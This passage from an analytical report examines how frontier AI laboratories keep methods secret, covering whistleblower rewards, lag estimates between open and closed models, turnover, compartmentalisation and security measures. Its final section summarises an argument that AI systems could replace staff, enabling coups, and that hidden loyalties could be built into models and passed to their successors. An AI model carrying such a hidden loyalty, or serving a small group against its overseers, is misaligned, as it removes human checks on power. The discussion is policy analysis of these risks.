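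The median organisation in the sample was also much larger than a frontier laboratory, with about 38,000 employees. In a field as small as AI research, a company may find it easier to guess who made a report, and the whistleblower may lose more friends and job prospects.

### Rewards, anonymity and staffing

Beri and Baker want an AI whistleblower office to pay people a share of any fine that results from their report. They suggest a higher share than the SEC's 10–30%, because AI employees may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers. The reward should still be less than the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation together, pay the fine, collect a larger reward and split the profit.

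The fines would have to be large too. A researcher with $6 million in unvested shares and a one in four chance of dismissal, roughly the rate in Beri and Baker's sample, has an expected loss of $1.5 million. If the reward were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be at least $5 million to cover that loss, or $10 million if the report had only an even chance of success. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the reward would be at most $300,000 if California paid one. New York City's council is considering a reward scheme, which CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* calls the first of its kind in the country.

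Critics worry that rewards attract false reports and weaken people's moral reasons for coming forward. Beri and Baker accept that experiments on moral motivation have produced conflicting results. They argue that false reports do little harm if officials can screen them out, because companies are then punished only for real violations. Screening requires enough staff, and critics of the SEC say it has only 30 to 50 employees to sort tips. The agency received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. With 40 employees sorting them, each would have had about 600 tips.

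Beri and Baker also recommend that people be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or a secure website. Only four of the 30 people in their sample had sought anonymity, all by giving material to journalists or WikiLeaks, and two of them lost it. They think demand for anonymity is higher than one would guess judging from famous cases, since an anonymous source makes a less memorable story. Other recommendations include a ban on retaliation and an advice service for employees who aren't sure whether their company has broken a rule.

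None of this would reward an employee for revealing a lawful secret lead, since there would be no fine to share.

### Whether the risk of exposure deters hoarding

A whistleblower programme might limit secret advantages even if nobody ever used it. Beri and Baker argue that countries would be less tempted to break an international AI agreement if they thought an insider might report them. A company deciding whether to hide a model could reason in the same way. If each of *n* people who know about the model has a chance *p* of reporting it, and they decide independently, then

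chance that at least one reports = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 200 people each independently have a 1% chance of disclosing a secret, the chance that at least one of them does is about 87%. A company that needed that many people to keep a secret would have to expect exposure, even though almost all of them would stay silent.

In practice employees wouldn't decide independently, because one dismissal can frighten all of them, and people who choose to join a company may share its view of what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among six ways of checking whether countries keep to an agreement. It describes them as simple and ready to use, but with uncertain effects that depend on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are.

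The threat of exposure also deters a company only if exposure would harm it. The disclosure of OpenAI's exit agreements embarrassed the company in front of its staff and potential recruits. News of a hidden model a year ahead of everyone else's might instead help a company by raising its value and attracting recruits. The threat of exposure is therefore more likely to deter a company from hiding a danger or breaking a safety rule than from keeping a capability secret. A legal duty to tell the government about large internal leads could change that.

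Deterrence would be hard to detect, because a company that released a model early for fear of exposure would look the same as one that released it early for the revenue. The threat of exposure could also make companies more secretive. On the same assumptions, reducing the number of people who know from 200 to 20 would cut the chance of a report from 87% to 18%.

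## How long a secret lead lasts

A secret lead lasts until a rival can do what the leader has kept to itself, whether the rival hired someone who knew the method, stole it or worked it out. Researchers have measured how long this takes for ordinary industrial technology and for AI models that companies have released. Nobody has published such a measurement for methods that a frontier laboratory keeps secret, so any estimate has to be based on those two kinds of evidence.

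### How soon rivals found out in older industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned about their new technology. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year.

At the pace Mansfield found, rivals of a company that took three years to develop a product would hear about the decision 12 to 18 months into development. Laboratories develop AI models in less than three years, so a model could be on sale before rivals knew about the decision to build it. But news seems to travel faster in AI. Reuters first reported on Q* about ten months before OpenAI released o1.

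Building on a technology takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers to measure how quickly ideas spread through the American economy. Science took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another, and technology took 4.8 years among the same firms. Anyone could read the papers, so secrecy can't explain the 3.3-year delay.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

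Researchers usually measure the lag in AI, the time one developer takes to match another's capability, by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average three months behind on this index between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind from January to late May 2026.

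To get the newer figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best model of the time was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled results and leniently counted an open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, which is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months before Kimi K2.6.

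The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag only for cyberattack skills. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

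Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest figures, which are at or near the upper end of AISI's range. By these figures, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is six to seven months behind on cyber skills, and open-weight models are about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI has also compared countries instead of open and closed models.

| Comparison | Period or models | Lag | Source |
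|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, many tests | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American, many tests | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
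| Open-weight and closed, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, furniture photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank, and the two organisations use different tests.

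These estimates are also all backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the usual measure is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If a leader releases a model that rivals will need a year to match, the backward-looking lag that day might still be four months. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index and matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), but the best closed model by then scored 60. AISI similarly warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

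### Why these lags do not measure a secret lead

All the AI comparisons count time from the date a company releases a model. If a laboratory first uses a model internally for a year, the comparisons omit that year, and they omit models that are never released. Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models.

An open-weight developer is also a poor proxy for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Those companies hire most of the researchers who leave Google DeepMind, so they may match a secret method long before an open-weight developer does, without anyone outside noticing.

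Even where the timing is right, a follower's score reflects everything that helped it, including published research, its own discoveries, distillation, leaks and recruits. Distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws in joint testing by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, according to The Decoder. A model that learned from a rival's answers might do well on familiar kinds of test and badly on harder work.

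### What o1 and R1 show about cause

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open-weight reasoning model but says it did not fully catch up. Open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

By release dates, OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted about four months. But by Buck's count OpenAI had already kept o1 secret for about ten months, so the whole interval was nearer 14. (The version inside OpenAI at the start was probably weaker than the one it released, so 14 months may be too long.)

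DeepSeek could have closed the gap in several ways. The release of o1 proved that the approach worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others realise that they can do it too and put more effort into it. Two months before the release, Reuters had also pointed to a related published method. DeepSeek had relevant research of its own, having published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1.

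DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models. Some analysts look for signs of distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI's Anson Ho says these comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs and later switched to Google's, but he isn't sure how far to trust the method. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to copy. Ho adds that distillation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a model that reasons well in many settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

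Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many. DeepSeek might have needed so much less because its methods were more efficient or because it drew partly on models that others had paid to train, and the computing budgets don't show which. Nobody has publicly traced any part of R1 to a person who had worked at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that insiders played no role, since a helpful conversation would leave no public trace.

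Release dates can also make a lag look longer than it was. Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is true, most of those months went on training, testing and business decisions, and OpenAI's lead in method over Anthropic lasted no more than about two weeks after the announcement.

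Protein-structure prediction is a cleaner case. After DeepMind showed in late 2020 how well AlphaFold 2 worked, a small academic team took about seven months to build RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The team knew the outline of the design but not the detailed architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's own paper. Outsiders can therefore achieve most of a leader's performance within months if they know that something works and roughly how. The team would have known neither if DeepMind had said nothing in 2020.

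### Data that could isolate the effect of job moves

Measuring how much job moves shorten a lead would require dated records from at least two laboratories, showing when each began to use a method and which of the people who moved between them knew it. It would also require the dates when any information about the method appeared in papers, press reports or a released model.

The comparison could then work much like Singh and Agrawal's study of patents. Suppose laboratory B eventually adopts 40 of laboratory A's methods. For 20 of them, someone who knew the method had moved from A to B, and B started using it after five months on average. For 20 similar methods, nobody who knew the method had moved, and B took eight months on average. Job moves would account for a saving of three months, and without them B would still have adopted the first 20 methods after about eight months. A researcher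 would also have to include the methods that B never adopted, because leaving them out would make B look faster than it was.

Non-compete clauses could help show whether job moves spread a laboratory's methods. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some senior researchers to longer clauses than other staff. If job moves do spread its methods, rivals should take longer to start using what those senior researchers know than what other staff know. The comparison is imperfect because senior researchers know different things. The spread of methods that a laboratory used only in unreleased models would also be informative, because nobody outside could have distilled those models.

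Laboratories hold most of these records and have little reason to share them. Apple's suit against OpenAI shows that a court can force a company to hand over some of its hiring records. An evaluator with access to several laboratories could also, in principle, compare their research logs.

### The size of a lead

A lag in months doesn't say how large an advantage the leader has, because that depends on how fast the field is moving. If better methods multiply effective computing power by a factor *g* each year, and each method reaches rivals after *t* years, then

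lead = gᵗ

With *g* = 3, a four-month method lag gives the leader 3^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 times the effective computing power of a rival with the same chips. An 18-month lag, the upper end of Mansfield's range for development decisions, gives the leader 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2 times as much as the rival.

The formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, that every method reaches a rival after the same delay, and that the rival can use each one immediately but discovers none itself. It also assumes that a method is equally valuable at every scale.

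The value of 3 for *g* comes from an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their more exact figure as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That corresponds to a *g* of about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Others think progress is faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 across several studies.

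| Yearly improvement in methods (*g*) | Lead after 4 months | Lead after 7 months | Lead after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 11 | 465 |

The figure of 60 is probably too high for this purpose. It seems to describe how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Developers who are catching up can use distillation and published work, but a leader has to find new methods without that help.

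Suppose that research speeds up by a factor *s* but secrets take as long as before to get out. The lead becomes g^(s × t). With *g* = 3, *s* = 10 and a lag of four months, it is 3^(10/3), or about 39 times. A four-month delay would then protect as much progress as 40 months did before. Job moves could plausibly stay slow, since people would still need weeks or months to interview, resign and settle into a new job, even if their employers' AI systems worked much faster.

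### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The best evidence so far comes from a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that the pace had roughly doubled, but that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty.

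In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as the individuals in it say they do. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, which makes the result more important for secret methods than the factor of 1.9 suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, this would multiply effective computing power by 15 a year. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the yearly factor becomes 15^1.9, or about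 172. If computation still contributes a factor of five, methods must contribute about 34 instead of three. A four-month lead in methods would then multiply effective computing power by about 3.2 instead of 1.4, or by 1.9 to 8.8 across METR's wider range.

This conversion is rough because it counts any improvement that doesn't come from more computation as a better method, and it assumes that each doubling of effective computing power adds the same number of points to the index. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

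Someone who looked only at released models could easily miss the acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best released models have improved at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes hard to deny only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's report covered three of these models, which had finished training between July and October 2026. Public comparisons of open and closed models leave out unreleased models, so they can show a steady lag while a company's internal lead grows.

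Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The decision suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals lack at least some of what it knows.

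### Rivals without the hardware

A rival that learns a secret may lack the computing power to use it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Ho doubts that copying a competitor's methods can make up for a tenfold gap, partly because the larger company can copy the smaller one too.

Some methods also help a small developer very little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gains from better methods depend strongly on the scale of training, and that growing computing budgets may explain much of what looks like steady invention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better methods help only up to a limit set by the developer's computing power. Suppose a leader has ten units of computing power and a rival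 has two, and the leader's methods would multiply either one's results by six if there were no limit. The leader gets 10 × 6 = 60. If the rival's computing power limits its multiplier to two, it gets 2 × 2 = 4, and learning all of the leader's methods would not raise that.

Real methods are probably less one-sided than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs, and that a developer short of chips might find methods that work well on small ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that more computation has driven most progress at the frontier, while better methods have mattered most for making cheaper models below it. If so, a large lead in methods would often be less decisive than the formula implies. But the same study finds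 that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is private to individual developers and may spread slowly.

### Insights that expire

In the formula, a lead builds up as if every method stayed useful, but sometimes a new approach makes an older advantage irrelevant. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made significant advances over GPT-4 in the first half of 2024, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but o1 and other reasoning models then completely eclipsed them. A rival that spent that summer trying to discover Anthropic's methods would have done better to start work on reasoning models.

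Faster research would also make much more of a departing researcher's knowledge go out of date during a non-compete. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of about 1.7 during a six-month wait. If research ran ten times faster, the same wait would contain five years of progress at the old pace, and methods would improve by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Much of what the researcher remembered about particular training settings would then be obsolete.

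### When the followers speed up too

If AI systems speed up research at the leading laboratory, they will probably also speed it up at the others, which can then rediscover more of the leader's methods before anyone brings them. Let *f* be the share of the leader's recent progress that a follower finds independently, counted so that each doubling weighs the same. The lead is then

lead = g^(s × t × (1 − f))

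With research ten times faster and a four-month lag, the lead is 39-fold if the follower finds none of the progress itself. It falls to about 6-fold if the follower finds half, and to 1.4-fold, the same as before the speed-up, if it finds nine-tenths.

The share *f* probably depends on how many AI systems the follower can run to do research. A leader with more chips can run more of them, and if it keeps its best model to itself, it can also run better ones. Ho expects this to widen the gap between companies with a lot of computing power and those with little, even if the difference in their hardware stays the same. In April 2026, he thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. METR's finding seven months later suggests that at least one company is now seeing larger gains than that.

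Followers can't shorten every part of the lag. Ho points out that a company which understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. At *g* = 3, that delay alone gives a lead of about 1.3 times. If research ran ten times faster but training still took three months, the lead would be nearly 16 times, even if the follower learned every secret immediately.

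## How laboratories restrict what their own staff know

A laboratory can limit what a rival learns from hiring one of its researchers by controlling how much that researcher knows. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have tightened internal secrecy in recent years. Most public information about this comes from press reports that rely on unnamed staff. Anthropic also described some of its worries in its registration statement, which a company must file with the SEC before selling shares to the public.

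### Closed projects and closed buildings

Compartmentalisation means giving employees access only to the parts of a project they need. OpenAI calls this "information tenting". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that only people formally "read in" to a project may see its files or discuss it, and that OpenAI moved projects including o1 to isolated, offline computers. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that the company also limited where staff could talk about sensitive work and blocked its computers from connecting to the internet without approval. Constantin's November 2026 summary of the Financial Times adds turnstiles and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms.

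When a laboratory restricts a project's details to selected staff, an engineer outside that group who joins a rival might know the project's codename and roughly how many chips it uses, but probably not the method. Engineers who do know the method can still resign.

Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter. Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The closed building keeps other employees from overhearing conversations or reading whiteboards. It did not stop the laboratory's own recruits from leaving, and some soon went to OpenAI.

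Separate rooms also do little good if everyone shares the same files. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report syndicated by NDTV, cites five people who said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or critical details of its models. These accounts could both be true, since a company can guard its most important project closely and still let thousands of employees read about many smaller ones.

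The shared code was large and confusing, which may once have put off thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the shared repository. Prosecutors say Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, used an AI tool built for OpenAI's staff to find out which officials would meet Saudi ministers. Employees with far more access than their jobs require may never have used most of it, but an AI assistant makes it easy to use.

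### Permissions, vetting and staff who watch for spies

In March 2025 Anthropic announced "multiple clearance levels" for its data and a set of permissions for each job, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. These are the company's own categories, not government clearances. Under such a system, a chatbot tester might be able to question a new model but not open the code that trained it.

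Companies can also log who opens or copies each file. Logs help catch people who take documents, although Google's monitoring missed Linwei Ding's uploads for more than a year. Logs can also help an employer show in court that it took reasonable steps to protect a secret. But a log can show only that a researcher read a training recipe, not whether the researcher remembered it or told anyone about it.

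Personnel vetting is meant to stop spies and impostors before they get access. Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors might put pressure on people after they join. Vetting during hiring can't prevent that pressure or predict that an honest recruit will receive a better offer two years later. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insider risks, says companies usually verify who someone is and then trust what they do, so they can miss a threat that develops later.

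Insider-risk teams try to notice such changes. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI agent, has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would search its offices for hidden recorders, more than a year before OpenAI found one in a conference room.

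OpenAI trains staff to recognise outsiders who may be seeking information, Mint reports. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The company tells staff not to wear its logo in public, to use screen covers on trains and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. This training may stop an employee from giving secrets to a spy, but it would do less to stop a conversation with an old friend at another laboratory, whom the employee has no reason to suspect.

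| Measure | What it can block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closed projects | Most employees learning the method | The people inside the project leaving |
| Separate buildings | Overheard talk, whiteboards, curious colleagues | Shared code and documents |
| Permissions and access logs | Bulk copying, or at least copying that nobody notices | Memory, and notes made by hand |
| Vetting | Impostors and applicants already working for someone else | Pressure or a change of mind after hiring |
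| Insider-risk teams | Some spying and theft | Lawful job moves |
| Limits on publishing | Rivals reading the method for free | Rivals hiring its inventors |

### Limits on publishing

Publishing rules restrict what researchers may tell outsiders. Google DeepMind embargoes some generative AI papers for six months and requires researchers to get several people's approval, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The report relied on seven current and former scientists, and some researchers told the newspaper that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible.

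DeepMind appears to have used its review of research papers to protect its reputation as well as its methods. ZDNet Korea, citing the Financial Times, says the company held back a paper that showed its Gemini model doing worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. A rival could have learned little about training from that result. DeepMind says it still publishes hundreds of papers.

An embargo may also make DeepMind's researchers more attractive to rivals. Competitors who can't read about a method in a paper have to rediscover it or hire someone who knows it. Publishing rules therefore protect a method best if the company can also keep the people who developed it.

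### Why guarding the weights does not guard the ideas

Much of the early public work on laboratory security was about model weights. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals who attack opportunistically, and level 3 should also stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. The researchers thought that no laboratory could reach level 5 at the time and that doing so would probably require government help.

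"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. This is practical because hardly anyone needs to copy the weights. Researchers can send a model questions, measure its answers and train it further through software that doesn't let them download the weights.

The size of the weights file also makes it harder to steal. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, as SemiAnalysis reported, and each takes two bytes, its weights fill about 3,600 gigabytes. A company that allowed only one gigabyte an hour to leave its secure systems would have 150 days to notice the theft. But a researcher could explain a new training method in a minute, and limiting outgoing data would not slow that down.

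Ideas are also harder to protect than weights because researchers have to understand a method to improve it. A company can keep a model's weights from almost all the staff who work on it, but they can't do their jobs without knowing the training recipe. The company has to choose who will know the recipe and accept that those people may leave.

### How many people can keep a secret

Suppose that 200 people know a method and 10% of them leave each year. Then about 20 people who know it will leave in the first year. If the company restricts the method to ten people and keeps them happier, so that only 5% leave each year, the chance that at least one of them leaves within a year is

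1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

These rates are illustrative. For comparison, TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the investment firm SignalFire measured how many of the employees each company hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. If people left at a steady rate, those figures imply the following.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly departures | Chance that at least one of ten leaves within a year |
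|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 86% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 89% |

So 10% is slightly better than the best of these companies managed, and 5% would be exceptional. But SignalFire's figures cover employees in general. People with access to the most valuable methods may have more shares to lose by leaving, but may also get better offers.

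Someone who leaves reveals a method to a rival only if they join it and use or describe the method there. At DeepMind, 60% of leavers went to close rivals in the year to August 2026. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the ten would join a close rival within a year is about 26% instead of 40%.

A company may also need to keep a secret for only a few months. The lag of open-weight models in early 2026 was roughly four months. At the illustrative rates, the group of ten has about an 84% chance of losing nobody in that time. The group of 200 would lose six or seven people, and its chance of losing nobody is less than one in a thousand.

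The formula holds only if each person decides independently, and researchers often don't. Tom Hurd of Zeki Data told Nolan that many people who leave DeepMind to start companies are "bringing some of their friends with them". When Jeff Dean left in August 2026, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left with him. If the group of ten always moved together, the chance of any departure in a year would be 5% instead of 40%, but all ten would go to the same place. The group would lose an average of half a person a year in both cases, but a rival gains more from a whole team.

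A single event, such as an unpopular dismissal or a rival offering $100 million packages, can also make everyone more likely to leave at once. Meta's 2023 paper on LLaMA had 14 authors, and 11 of them had left the company by 2025, TechRepublic reports. At Meta's average departure rate, one would expect about five to leave in two years. Recruiters can easily find famous authors, though a company could make this harder by not naming them.

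### What secrecy costs

Protecting secrets can slow the leader down directly. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. If the model's release slipped by the same amount, the delay would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead. A theft of the weights could have shortened the lead by far more.

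Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks AI companies usually put speed ahead of security. He wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's article on OpenAI's security.

Compartmentalisation also makes teams repeat one another's work. Suppose two teams have the same 20 ideas to test, only one of which works, and each team can test one idea a week. If they divide the list and share results, they find the one that works after 5.5 weeks on average. If neither is allowed to know what the other is doing, each team needs 10.5 weeks on average.

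Faults also take longer to find. If a training run becomes unstable because the data team changed a filter, an engineer who can't see the data project may spend days looking for the problem in the wrong code. City AM says that tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed their collaboration, but it gives no measurements. Nobody has published a study of how much time an AI laboratory loses this way.

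The evidence on recruitment is better, though still hard to interpret. In 2022–23, according to Zeki's data, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering staff hired in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 49%, but by 2025–26 it was only 18.6%. In the latest year, 19.2% of its leavers specialised in language models and systems that also handle images or sound, compared with 15.6% of its recruits. Those specialists were the most likely to be affected by the embargo, but they were also the people rivals most wanted to hire, so DeepMind might have lost many of them even under the old rules. ZDNet Korea says that some researchers reportedly left because of the restrictions.

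Anthropic's experience suggests that secrecy does not always deter researchers. The company announced its clearance levels in March 2025, and over that whole year it hired 22 research and engineering staff for every one who left. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that the company's registration statement still called competition for qualified employees exceptionally intense. Researchers may accept confidentiality rules at a fast-growing company whose aims they share, but resent them at a laboratory they joined to publish.

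If secrecy made staff more likely to leave, the departure rate would have to rise a lot before secrecy defeated its purpose. If a company cut the number of people who know a method from 200 to 50, and their yearly departure rate rose from 10% to 15%, it would lose seven or eight of those people a year instead of 20. The harm would be more obvious in a group that was already small. Among ten people, raising the yearly departure rate from 5% to 10% would increase the chance of losing at least one within a year from 40% to 65%.

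These restrictions also harm people outside the laboratories. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observes that private research slows the exchange of ideas through which the field grew. Restricting information also leaves fewer employees who know about a dangerous model and can report it.

### If AI systems replace the insiders

Even with all these measures, some employees know the method, because the company needs people to do the research. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove that need in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which examines how a small group might use AI to take power in a company or a country. Leaders have always depended on many people to carry out their plans. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and employees can resign or tell someone about the plan. If AI systems can do the work of all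 these people, a leader no longer needs their consent.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strongly employees can check a laboratory's leadership. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The threat worked because the company was worth little without its staff. If the board had had AI systems able to continue the research, it could have let the employees leave.

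Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A company's head could replace employees with AI systems trained to obey only the head. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, and its successors might inherit that loyalty if the model helped train them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. The last danger is the most relevant to secret AI advantages, and it is greater if the systems also speed up AI research, because the group's lead would grow while fewer people knew about it.

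The argument also applies to ordinary job moves, because copies of a model don't leave for a rival or talk shop with friends at other companies. Nor do they report concerns to California's Attorney General, unless someone has trained them to and given them the means. If three people directed AI systems that did all the other work, an annual departure rate of 5% would mean a 14% chance that at least one of them left within a year. Anyone who left might not be able to explain a method that the AI systems had developed.

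In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and they led or did the rest. The figures are uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also said in its registration statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

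If the number of people who must know a method fell in proportion to the share of research that people lead, a group of 200 would shrink to 148. With 10% leaving each year, about 15 would leave instead of 20, which is still more than enough to carry the method to a rival. At 95% automation, the group would be ten, and only one would leave in an average year. On this simple assumption, automation would not come close to stopping departing staff from spreading methods until its final stages. The present effect is even smaller because people who supervise Claude's experiments can learn from the results and take that knowledge to a new job.

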